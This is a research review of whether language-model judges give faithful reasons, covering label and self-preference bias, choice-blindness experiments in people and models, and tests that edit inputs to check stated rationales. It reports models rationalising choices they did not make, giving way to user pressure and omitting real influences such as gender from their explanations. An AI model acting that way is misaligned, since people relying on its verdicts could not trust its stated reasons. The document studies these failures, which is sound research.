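A stable verdict doesn't show that the judge's rationale is faithful. In the published prompt, the labels appear next to the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so they can influence which passages it quotes. A reader can check that a quotation is accurate but can't tell why the judge chose it over another. Removing the labels before the first step would be safer. The test of the protocol was also easy in one respect, because nearly all pairs were ties and a judge that always declared a tie would have been perfectly stable. In a separate test, the five judges did prefer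 modern summaries to those of the older programs almost unanimously, but the paper doesn't state which prompt that test used.

### Labels and the models of 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much labels still matter. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving a famous recent model's name to the worse answer and an old, weak model's name to the better one. They tested 439 pairs on five judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They measured how often the new names changed a judge's verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they sent the original prompt twice. They called a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was above 5 in 100. None of the judges met that standard, but the prompt told them not to favour certain names, as many judging prompts do.

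In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) also found that labels had little effect on models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave comparatively stable evaluations of comments containing logical fallacies, whether the label credited a human, an AI or both. The 505 people in the study were more easily misled by a fallacy when the label credited a human, with or without help from AI.

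*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports the opposite for literary passages. Labels changed the preferences of 13 models by 34.3 percentage points and those of people by 13.7. The task probably explains much of the disagreement. A judge can find a fallacy in the text, whereas judgments of literary style leave more room for the label to have an influence, as those in LitBench did. Some of the labels also named the French writer Raymond Queneau, so they conveyed his reputation as well as human authorship.

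*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that labels still affect strong models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every set drew on the same ready-made sentences, no judge could recognise its own writing style. Chae and colleagues then had each judge score the same sets labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model, regardless of which model had made them.

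The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own, and all ten judges gave higher average scores under that label. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect, which was expected because Chae and colleagues had matched the sets for quality in advance.

The models also scored the sets without labels, which shows whether each label raised or lowered the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores by 0.30 for sets labelled as its own and lowered them by 0.34 for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 for sets labelled as its own and left the others nearly unchanged. GPT-5.5 left its scores unchanged for sets labelled as its own and lowered the others by 0.34. Comparing only the two labels would have shown that all three models favoured sets labelled as their own, but not how these effects differed.

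Repeating the experiment with research proposals gave a smaller effect. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. So a label can change which merits and faults a judge finds in a text, as well as its overall score.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) shows how an average can hide such effects. Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He varied only a file name in the prompt, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination of text and name 152 times.

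The average effects were small. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower under a model's name than under no name or the name Sergey. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. The effects on single texts were much larger and went in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. Over all four texts, its scores were only 0.10 points lower under its own family's name.

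A second study with 90 texts written by models confirmed the pattern. All three judges scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name credited a model instead of a person. But for Claude Sonnet 5.5, this constant preference made up only about 18% of the variation that labels caused, and the rest depended on the text. Effects that vary by text can cancel out in a difference in win rates, which is a reason for caution about the near-zero shifts for gender and ethnicity in the older judges.

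These findings are compatible with those of Lukassen and colleagues. A shift of a few tenths of a point, like the effect of the slot an answer appears in, will rarely change a verdict unless the two answers are close. The kind of label also matters. Merely naming a source may have very little effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a note naming a source but asserting nothing influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 about as much as a meaningless note of equal length.

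The newer studies provide little evidence about judges' stated reasons. Popov told his judges to return only a number. Chae and colleagues analysed scores, although their judges also wrote justifications of two or three sentences in the round without labels. Lukassen and colleagues' judges explained every verdict, typically in 90 to 540 tokens, but the paper counts changed verdicts, not mentions of the cue. Claude 3 Haiku's failure to mention dates is well documented, but these three studies leave open how often current judges that follow a label report this in their explanations.

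## Judges and people told that they chose the other answer

Psychologists found the same kind of omission in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

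Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. With 52 people, that means 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If position had no effect, a split this uneven would occur between 1% and 2% of the time. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They saw it again when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

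Later studies found position effects that did not always favour the right. Nakajima and colleagues cite a replication with mixed results and another, with athletic socks, in which only people in a hurry preferred the right. American supermarket shoppers took identical goods mostly from the middle of the shelf, while Japanese shoppers took more from the right. Nakajima and colleagues have no simple explanation for this difference but suspect that the Japanese shoppers favoured the right because most were right-handed. In a mock shop, people using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. The direction of model judges' position bias also varies with the situation.

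The stockings study shows an effect on the group but can't identify which individuals were affected, and this variation does not address that weakness. Under an even split, 13 people would have picked the rightmost pair. In fact 21 did, so position explains perhaps 8 of those choices, and some of the people who denied its influence may have been right about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life.

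In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an early version of the acknowledgment rate. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name a detergent, to see whether more of them would think of Tide. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given those answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could recall them. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. For each expected answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%. Above 100%, more students reported an influence than were estimated to have been influenced, so an admission was not reliable evidence either.

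### Reasons for a face they had not picked

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. An experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked for reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

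The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if everything they reported in later interviews is counted. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Among the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

Some of the reasons referred to features that only the substituted face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited dark hair as the reason. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Raters who did not know which choices were real scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ between real and swapped choices. Johansson and colleagues describe a radical reading in which this casts suspicion on the reasons people give for their real choices too. The similarity alone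 does not support that reading, because an invented explanation can sound like one that reports a real cause.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the swap with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

The main criticism of this research is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computer version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, but after a general question at the end, 75% of participants had reported at least one problem.

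In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and in 8 of 30 rounds the computer showed them the photograph they had not chosen as if it were their choice. They reported 56.4% of these swaps at the time, and 92.1% when the swaps they identified afterwards are included. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they had not reported.

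This set-up made the swaps easier to notice, because there were more of them and people looked at each wrong photograph for five seconds before speaking. Some people may also have identified swaps afterwards by working out which photograph they would have preferred. That can't be the whole explanation, because 30 of the 41 described the swaps before the experimenters revealed them.

Ten people never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph in front of them. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it doesn't make their stated reasons more trustworthy, because people who know they didn't choose a photograph can still explain fluently why it is the better one.

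### Annotators shown the response they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to comparing AI responses, a task that model judges often take over from people. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked the annotator to justify the choice. In four rounds per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

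The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and apparently missed the other 182 (91%). Wu used language models to sort the justifications by the response they referred to, then checked the results by hand.

| What the annotator wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
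| Reasons that fit the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the clearest parallel to the case of the dark-haired woman. One annotator compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other explanation, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the annotator praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

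The 69 reasons that fit the original choice are harder to interpret. Wu takes them as a sign of implicit memory, in which people retain their choice without recognising the swap. A simpler possibility is that the annotators already had a reason in mind and typed it without reading the page closely. Their reasons could then be faithful accounts of their original choice. So only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the substituted response, although 91% contained no objection.

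The pairs may also have been easy to confuse. The annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance. Some noticed more than they reported, as in the study by Grassi and colleagues. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu connects these results to reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers. Wu trained two small reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when Wu reversed a sixth of the choices for one model and a third for the other. Reversing a sixth lowered the first model's accuracy on a standard check by less than 3 percentage points. This is a useful warning about bad labels, but the swaps in the annotator study don't show that labels are bad. They happened after the annotators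 had chosen and affected only the page that asked for reasons, so 91% is not an estimate of how many recorded choices are wrong.

### Fifteen models told the same thing

Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. In the next message, the experimenter congratulated the model as if it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. A control condition used the same wording but named the response the model had chosen.

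Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as accepting the claim or not, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the classification, it agreed on 95.8% of the replies. The 4.2% disagreement rate is about as high as the lowest acceptance rate among the six models, so the lower rates are uncertain.

In one example of acceptance, DeepSeek-V3 first chose Response B, praising its attempt to move the conversation towards practical steps, and criticised A as vague and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it gave A as its choice and praised A for answering the user's request directly. It now criticised B for introducing "an unnecessary and confusing tangent", apparently the same move towards practical steps it had praised earlier.

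In *Tampered ML*, a judge similarly called one exclusion rule a red flag in one order and a strength in the other. The cause is easier to identify here, because only a message containing a false claim came between the two rationales. But this exchange comes from a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims, so it illustrates a rare failure.

Wu reports that models accepted the claim that they had chosen the other answer more often when their first preference was weak. This would fit the finding that close pairs are the most sensitive to order, but Wu did not measure how strongly the models preferred a response. Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human label in the data set and as weak if it did not. A model can firmly prefer a response that an annotator rejected, and the people who built the data set agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, so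 a mismatch with the label is poor evidence that a preference was weak.

### When only the letter remains

In a further condition, Wu had the models give only a letter in their first reply, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models but fell in one, and six models caught almost every false claim whether or not they gave reasons. The abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50% but omits that this figure comes from a single model.

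Wu concludes that some models detect the false claim by comparing it with the text of their earlier reasons, while others reread the two responses. Neither process resembles a person remembering a choice. The letter each model had chosen was still in the conversation, so even DeepSeek-R1 could have checked the claim by reading it. A paragraph of reasons for B probably makes the mistake easier to notice. It also makes arguing for A more awkward, because the model would have to contradict its own reasons as well as the letter.

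A model that accepts the wrong answer as its own may still have noticed the mistake. The message asks for an argument in favour of A, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one, much as the silent participants in Grassi and colleagues' study played along with what they took to be part of the experiment. Pupil size can't be measured in a model, but its chain of thought might show that it had noticed. Wu removed the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, so the results for those models can't show whether they noticed. Young's comparison of chains of thought with replies, described earlier, suggests that the chains of thought are worth checking, since many models discussed a hint only there.

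The main difference between the experiments on models and those on people is that the models had both responses and their first reply in front of them. Participants in the face experiment had to rely on memory, as did Wu's annotators, who could no longer see the page with both responses. A person with a written note of each choice would presumably catch most swaps too. The gap between 91% missed swaps for people and acceptance rates below 2% for models therefore does not show that models know their own preferences better than people do.

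### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

Wu also tested open pressure by correctly naming the model's choice, then saying that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. About half of the thirteen models with valid results gave way in at least 91.4% of trials. Wu left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false claim. Most of these thirteen models had corrected a false statement about their choice, so they gave way even though they could tell which response they had preferred.

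A model can reasonably give way to a user, because the user's opinion is some evidence of which response users prefer. But if the model then defends its new choice only by the merits of the response, its rationale omits the user's opinion, which is what changed its verdict. Wu counted how often models gave way but did not count how often they credited the user.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how seeing its first answer affects whether a model keeps it. Gemma 3 12B answered two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, and answered again. In half of the trials its first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half the experimenters replaced it with "xx".

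Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of trials when the first was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When Gemma received advice that contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to keep a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on how people become more convinced of an option once they have chosen it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed the bias.

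The bias disappeared when the experimenters said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So seeing the answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the conversation presented it as Gemma's own.

One of Kumaran and colleagues' additional tests is closer to the card trick than Wu's false claim is, because it altered the record itself. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and it always got this right on the first try. The experimenters then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not simply copying what the conversation attributed to it. It kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials, though misleading advice may explain some of those.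 The experimenters asked only for answers, so the test doesn't show what reasons Gemma would have given for keeping the wrong number. A judge comparing two competent answers to a question about a sticking door would also have much less reason to reject a planted verdict than Gemma had to reject an odd number.

These results help explain how the same models can resist a false claim and yield to pressure. A visible first answer made Gemma more confident without new evidence. But contrary advice lowered its confidence about twice as much as the rules of probability justified, even after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the effect of the visible answer. Wu's calm message misstated the record without objecting to the answer, and most models corrected the error.

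### Explaining a choice made by chance

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a model can explain a choice it never made. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program wrote "DONE" in the model's place, then wrote some questions to the model and the answers to them. Finally, the model had to say which option it had chosen.

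The text before the final question was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time it reached that question. If it had secretly chosen option 8 in one run and option 3 in another, its state would have differed between them. The two models tested, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, still spread their answers over the ten options, so those answers could not be reports of different earlier choices.

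When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could report a choice that was in the prompt. Shkolnikov also let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The models then favoured that option in about 99% of cases. When asked why they had chosen it, they explained whichever option the sampling had produced. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, such as the option being even-numbered, the models repeated that reason.

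Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. However, the test of explanations was narrow. The model had to begin its reply with "I chose index N because", where N was the option's number, and Shkolnikov scored which number it named. The model therefore had to give a reason and could not answer that the choice was random. The test shows that explanations follow the option in the conversation, but it does not measure how convincing or detailed they are.

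The same logic applies to a judge that gives its verdict first. Suppose that, with one fixed prompt, the judge picks the wax answer in 80% of runs and the hinge answer in 20%. The runs are identical until the system randomly draws the verdict letter, and the judge then argues for whichever answer was drawn. Its rationale can still correctly explain why the wax answer was the more likely choice but, as with position flips, the merits of the answers can't explain why the verdicts differ.

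Like some of Wu's annotators, the models started with an option and then built reasons for it. The annotators drew theirs from the response on the page, and the models drew theirs from the option in the conversation. But a model has hardly any grounds for choosing a particular secret number, whereas two answers about a door differ in ways that can produce both a verdict and an accurate explanation of it. The secret-choice test therefore shows that a model can explain a choice it had no reason to make, but it doesn't measure how often judges do this.

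## Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

When a judge faults an answer for omitting something, an experimenter can add it and ask again in a new conversation. The judge of the door advice faulted the hinge answer for never mentioning humidity. Suppose the experimenter adds a sentence about humidity to the hinge answer. If the wax answer still wins, the omission alone did not decide the verdict. If the hinge answer now wins, the omission may have mattered, but any extra sentence might have had the same effect.

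Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test with controls for the extra sentence. The models answered factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. They then had to name a candidate they had ruled out and state what its profile lacked.

### One film question in five versions

One question asked which film's director died later, that of *The Hole* (1960) or that of *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. It had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because "the profile does not mention the director's death". Rastogi then asked the question again in five versions, each in a new conversation:

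- The first version repeated the question with nothing changed.
- The second added the named fact to the named rival. A sentence from another film's profile, with the title changed, now stated that the director of *The Hole in the Wall* died in 2010.
- The third added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the named rival. It described the film as a season of a Chilean football league.
- The fourth added the sentence about the director's death to *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned.
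- The fifth added the football sentence to *The Subterraneans*.

Only the second version changed the choice. Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the added sentence as its reason. Chance can't explain the switch, because the models always took the most probable token, and none of the 1,264 unedited repeats in the study changed the choice.

The added sentence was false, but it can still test whether the death's absence from the profile kept the film from winning. A more awkward problem is that the question never asked about *The Hole in the Wall*. The model therefore had a better reason to reject the film than the one it gave, and the switch produced a wrong answer.

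### What moved the choices

Rastogi's largest run had three parts. In one, three models with seven or eight billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) chose among four candidates. In another, three different models did the same. In the third, the first three models chose among six.

To compare two edits, Rastogi counted the questions on which only one of them moved the choice to the edited candidate. With the original models and four candidates, only the named fact moved the choice on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence did on 7. The odds ratio is 25/7 = 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The table gives the counts for every comparison. An asterisk marks comparisons that remained statistically significant after correcting for all twelve.

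| Edits compared | Original models, four candidates | Different models, four candidates | Original models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact vs irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Named fact vs irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Named fact, at the named rival vs the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
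| Irrelevant sentence, at the named rival vs the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

The named fact moved the choice to the rival on 18 more questions than the irrelevant sentence did, out of about 380. That is a difference of less than 5 percentage points, so the ratio of 3.57 makes the effect sound larger than it is. The result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models, but it did not reach significance with the different models or with six candidates. These two results are weak evidence against an effect, because few choices moved and the named fact moved more of them than the irrelevant sentence each time. The different models also all derive from Qwen, so they add little variety.

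Rastogi designed the study mainly to test the effect of adding the named fact to the unmentioned candidate's profile. That profile also lacked the fact, so a model whose choice really depended on a date of death should respond to one there too. With four candidates, the result of 17 to 6 was not significant after the correction, while the result with six candidates was significant only because of Mistral.

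The strongest result is unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the named rival but not to the unmentioned candidate on 36 questions, and the reverse happened on 9. Each version was a new conversation, so the model could not have remembered its earlier rejection. The rival was usually the stronger contender. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned candidate, so a smaller change could put it first. When Rastogi kept only the questions where the two started with similar probabilities, the count was 8 to 1, but nearly all of those questions came from Llama, so this doesn't settle whether the rival's higher starting probability explains the difference.

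A second measure, the probability that the model gave to each candidate's letter, contradicts this result. By that measure, the irrelevant sentence helped the named rival slightly less than the unmentioned candidate. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none. But by the same measure, the named fact helped more than the irrelevant sentence in all three parts and for both candidates, by 2 to 5 percentage points.

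Someone who only added the missing fact and checked for a change would therefore attribute some switches to the stated reason that an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football could also have caused. Even Rastogi's control is imperfect, because the repairs read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the third of questions where the repairs and irrelevant sentences were closest in fluency, the ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant, although the smaller sample also makes significance harder to reach. Rastogi concludes that the comparisons put an upper limit on the effect of the named fact but don't establish the effect.

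### Complaints about facts that were there

The test works only if the fact is missing from the profile. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific defect, the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing.

The rate was the same whether or not the prompt had asked for a rejected candidate, but the models gave such reasons more often when asked. In a pilot with 40 questions, they named something that a rival lacked on 20.8% of questions unprompted and on 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. The models gave many of these reasons only because they were asked, so it is less likely that all of the reasons describe something that had already shaped the choice.

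Rastogi also found a serious error in the program that extracted the models' choices from their replies. A reply that explains a choice usually names the rejected candidate too, and in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, the program recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one. Without the correction, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four. A program that extracts verdicts from a judge's explanations could make the same mistake.

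### Who writes the edit, and what the test measures

Rastogi starts with a reason the model stated, edits the text so that the reason no longer applies, and checks whether the model's choice changes. Most earlier tests instead start by finding an edit that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a small model to write the edits. In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit and had to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" followed. It answered that this was uncertain, because not all men are tall. When the editing model changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which makes sense given the black suit, but the explanation was that a man is not a tall person. When they added random insertions to the search, they found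 an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for up to 59% of test questions. They warn that this is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness, and the search tried many insertions on each question.

Their second test is closer to Rastogi's because it builds a new question from the explanation. One model had explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second follows from the first, contradicting its explanation.

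A model could pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input in every explanation. To prevent this, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that mentions everything gets no credit. Across 75 models, larger ones generally scored higher, but even large models sometimes failed to mention a word that had changed their answer. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved Qwen2.5 72B from almost certain that a text left open whether a man was outdoors to 94% confident that he was. Its explanation never mentioned "greyish", which, like a slot, is no reason for the answer.

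Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word exactly when it had changed the answer. The correlation between mentioning the word and its effect on the answer rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. Another kind of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still left those insertions out of their explanations. So a model can have usable information about an influence and not report it. The gains in correlation carried over poorly between inserted words and users' suggestions, so they may not extend to slots and labels.

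Inserting single words can make a text odd. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite whole facts, then compared how much each fact changed the answers with how often the explanations cited it. In the paper's introductory example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of trials. After Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70% of trials. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

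Their method also catches reasons that the explanation cites but that have little effect on the answer. On one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs and never her mental status, though her mental status affected the answer more than four times as much. The samples were small, with 30 questions per data set. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unmentioned influences by having a language model propose what to vary. This search found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered.

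*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of similar cases from real data instead of written edits. It measures how much a model's explanation of one case helps other models predict that model's answer to the other. Explanations from 18 models eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, which is good evidence that stated reasons carry information about later choices. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

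A model can also write the edit itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked models what would have to change for them to reverse a prediction about someone's income. The proposed changes worked 97% of the time, but many were larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% worked. A judge's advice on how the losing answer could have won therefore needs testing too.

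*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that applied edits to grading. One small model wrote medical answers that met or violated a stated criterion, and another judged them. The verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs of answers, though some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited the reasons instead of the answers. Twelve models marked chemistry answers by filling in a true-or-false checklist that fully determined the score. The experimenters then changed entries in the checklist and asked for the score again. The score matched the checklist in about 63% of cases before the edit and 58% after it. The share of cases that matched both times was 18 points lower than the share that matched before the edit, mostly because it required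 two matches. In fact-checking, where the models could often reach a verdict from the claim without the checklist, the match rate fell further, from about 70% before the edit to 55% after it.

### When the edit changes nothing

Even when a model changes its choice after the missing fact is supplied, its stated reason may not have caused the original decision. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency because they compare a model's outputs with each other. Rastogi accepts that the model could also switch because the edit drew attention to a candidate.

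More often, nothing changes. On questions that compared dates, adding the missing date made the named rival win only 59 times, or in about one in ten attempts. The reasons stated in the other cases were not necessarily invented, because a candidate can have several faults that would each rule it out. The housing application in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), for example, fails on two separate grounds. *The Hole in the Wall* had a second fault too, since the question was about other films.

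A stated reason can also affect the judgment too little to change the verdict. Suppose the wax answer leads by three points in the judge's assessment, one of them for explaining humidity. Adding that explanation to the hinge answer cuts the lead to two, and the wax answer still wins. Repeating the comparison many times with each version could reveal the effect. For example, the wax answer might win 95% of the time before the edit and 85% after it. Scores can also reveal the effect, but they need a control. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model's average score for human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29 after revisions based on its reviews. Only papers with low first scores were revised, so some of the rise could be chance. An irrelevant revision would have been a useful control.

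If adding the missing fact doesn't change the verdict, how much that counts against the rationale depends on its wording. "The hinge answer lost because it never mentions humidity" implies that the answer would have won with a remark about humidity, so an unchanged verdict contradicts it. "The hinge answer never mentions humidity" only identifies a weakness, so an unchanged verdict doesn't contradict it. The experimenter can then remove every difference cited in the rationale by adding both the remark about humidity and a lasting repair. If the hinge answer still loses, something not mentioned in the rationale is keeping the wax answer ahead, and swapping the two answers' slots would show whether the slot is the cause.

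## Whether the verdict is settled before the reasons are written

If the hinge answer still loses after an experimenter repairs every fault the judge cited, the judge may have favoured the wax answer before it wrote its reasons. The reasons would then only report a choice already made. A judge that gives its letter first has certainly chosen before it explains, since it can't go back and change the letter. For a judge that writes its reasons first, an earlier choice is a hypothesis, which researchers have tested by varying how much the judge writes before its verdict and by examining the numbers inside the model.

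Shkolnikov's secret-choice test relied on the fact that every run from the same prompt starts in the same state. If a reasons-first judge picks different answers in different runs, its verdict can't have been settled before the first word, although it may already have leaned toward one of them. If every run gives the same verdict, the judge may have settled it in advance, or it may need the reasoning to get there, just as someone doing long division gets the same answer every time without knowing it at the start.

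### Verdicts with and without reasoning

One test is to have the same judge decide with and without reasoning first. If the reasoning only reported a settled choice, the two verdicts would agree apart from chance. The verdict without reasoning also shows roughly what a judge would choose if it gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards, because the later explanation can't change the verdict, though the request for one in the prompt might.

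Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran this comparison on small Qwen3 models, which have a "thinking" mode in which they write out reasoning before the verdict. The prompt was the same with thinking on or off. The pairs came from RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives the results for the largest model tested, which has four billion parameters. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model chose the same answer in both orders of presentation.

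| Type of question | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

On the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, the thinking mode alone was right on 16.6% of the items and the other mode alone on 1.7%. Random changes would not favour one side by almost ten to one. So on roughly one item in seven, the judge would have chosen the wrong answer straight away but reasoning led it to the right one, which means those verdicts were not settled before the reasons were written.

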